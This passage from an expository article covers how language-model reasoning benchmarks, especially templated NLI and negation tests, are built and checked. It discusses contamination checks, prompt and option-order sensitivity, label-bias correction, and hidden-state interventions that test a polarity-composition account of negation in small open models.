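Researchers can respond to contamination by rerunning the generating program with new fillers. Some evidence suggests that new items help. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides part of each test item and asks a model to fill it in, since a model that has memorised an item should do this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the hidden part correctly much less often for newly generated problems than for existing benchmarks.

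That check would work badly on most NLI templates, because templated hypotheses repeat most of their premise's words. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a version of it on sentence pairs, Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43% to 70% of the hidden words, often by copying them from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 23% to 35%. Without that restriction, the check would make most templated test sets look contaminated.

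New fillers also leave the template itself unchanged, so a model that has learned from LoNLI's files that "but not" goes with "contradiction" will do just as well with new names and professions. Rozen and colleagues' results suggest changing the range of numbers and the structure of the sentences too. An author can also make the items longer. *BeyondBench* (2025) adjusts the size of its problems, from easy to very hard, and uses them to test 101 models. A comparative template could likewise grow from a chain of three people to one of ten, and a program could still work out the label.

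### The prompt as part of the test

A prompted model can fail because of the prompt, which is another form of the odd-template problem. Small changes in wording can lower a score, as "not correct" did in the test with "probably", and so can the order of the options. On Chung and colleagues' questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 32.4% and GPT-4 scored 32.2%. When a question counted as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four rotations, GPT-4 scored 12.3% and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 8.0%.

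They also added an instruction to answer *without* performing any logical reasoning. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on their own questions but rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor, a popular set of logic questions from exams. They take this as a sign that ReClor partly measures other skills. The evidence is weak, because the differences are small and the instruction surely didn't stop GPT-3.5 from reasoning. Template authors could still use the instruction as an easy check. If a model scores about as well with it, the test set may not require the ability it is meant to test.

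Models can also favour one label whatever the input. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score over all items from its score on each item, then choosing the highest-scoring label. This raised the share of above-chance accuracy that the model kept without nouns from 22% to 49%. The correction could introduce errors on LoNLI, because it pushes answers towards labels that a model rarely gives, and "neutral" is rarely the correct label there.

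### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a correct answer comes from the right kind of computation. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) tests this for negation. Each prompt gives one or three statements and a claim, and the model must choose T (the claim must be true), F (it must be false) or U (it can't be determined). The statements are simple, such as "John did not visit PlaceA".

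They propose that a model solves such a task in two steps. It finds out whether a statement and the claim describe the same event, and then whether the two agree in *polarity*, meaning that both are affirmative or both negative. In symbols:

$$r = \sum_i m_i \, p_i \, p_c$$

For statement *i*, $m_i$ is 1 if the statement's subject, verb and object match the claim's, and 0 otherwise. The polarities of the statement and the claim, $p_i$ and $p_c$, are +1 if affirmative and −1 if negative. The answer is T if *r* is 1, F if it is −1 and U if it is 0. For the statement "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", *r* = 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the answer is F. If the claim is about PlaceB, $m_i$ is 0 and the answer is U.

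Doan and colleagues first tested whether seven small open models could do the task at all:

| Model | Same event | Different event (answer U) | Choosing among three statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3% | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1% | 57.4% | 91.6% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9% | 51.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
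| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Four of the seven models scored under 60% when the events differed. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered T almost every time, which gets half of the items right in the other two columns. The prompt format may partly explain these results, since Doan and colleagues used only one and took the model's next letter as its answer without letting it reason. OLMo scored over 90% in both columns where one statement always matches the claim, so a test without neutral items would not have revealed its main weakness.

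Doan and colleagues then intervened on the *hidden states* (the vectors a model computes for each word at each layer) of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They ran a model on two prompts, copied a small part of a hidden state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. They searched for a separate part for each variable and used several controls, such as cases where copying the other prompt's answer would give the wrong result. They report accuracy on the control with the lowest accuracy.

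One study found a part for matching events at the end of the claim, which passed 88.4% of the time in Phi-4 Mini and 90.7% in Qwen3-8B. The part for agreement in polarity passed over 99% of the time in both models. The researchers located the polarity part using only "did not", but it worked equally well with "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". In another experiment, they tried to change the answer from U to T or F. Changing only one part succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while changing both succeeded 62.8% to 98.5% of the time.

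This supports the two steps, but not the exact multiplication in the formula. When Doan and colleagues copied the polarity part from a prompt where the events didn't match, the answer flipped almost regardless of that part's value. When the answer should have stayed the same, it did so only 0.1% to 13.5% of the time. If the events differ, the models may not compute whether the polarities agree, or they may represent that agreement in another way.

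The last test used 620 pairs, made from 155 MultiNLI examples that each appeared in four versions: neither sentence negated, only the first, only the second, or both. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the pairs right and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Qwen3-8B got all four versions right for only 54.8% of the examples, and Phi-4 Mini for only 18.1%. The parts that Doan and colleagues had found with the templates still worked to some extent. Copying the polarity part moved the preference between T and F in the predicted direction in 84% to 95% of cases. Copying the matching part to change U to T or F worked only about 65% of the time.

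Recognising that two sentences describe the same event is probably the harder step in natural text. In the templates, the subject, verb and object are either identical or different, while a MultiNLI hypothesis can describe the same event in entirely new words. The formula fails even on some simple sentences. "No one visited PlaceA" contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but the formula gives U because their subjects differ.
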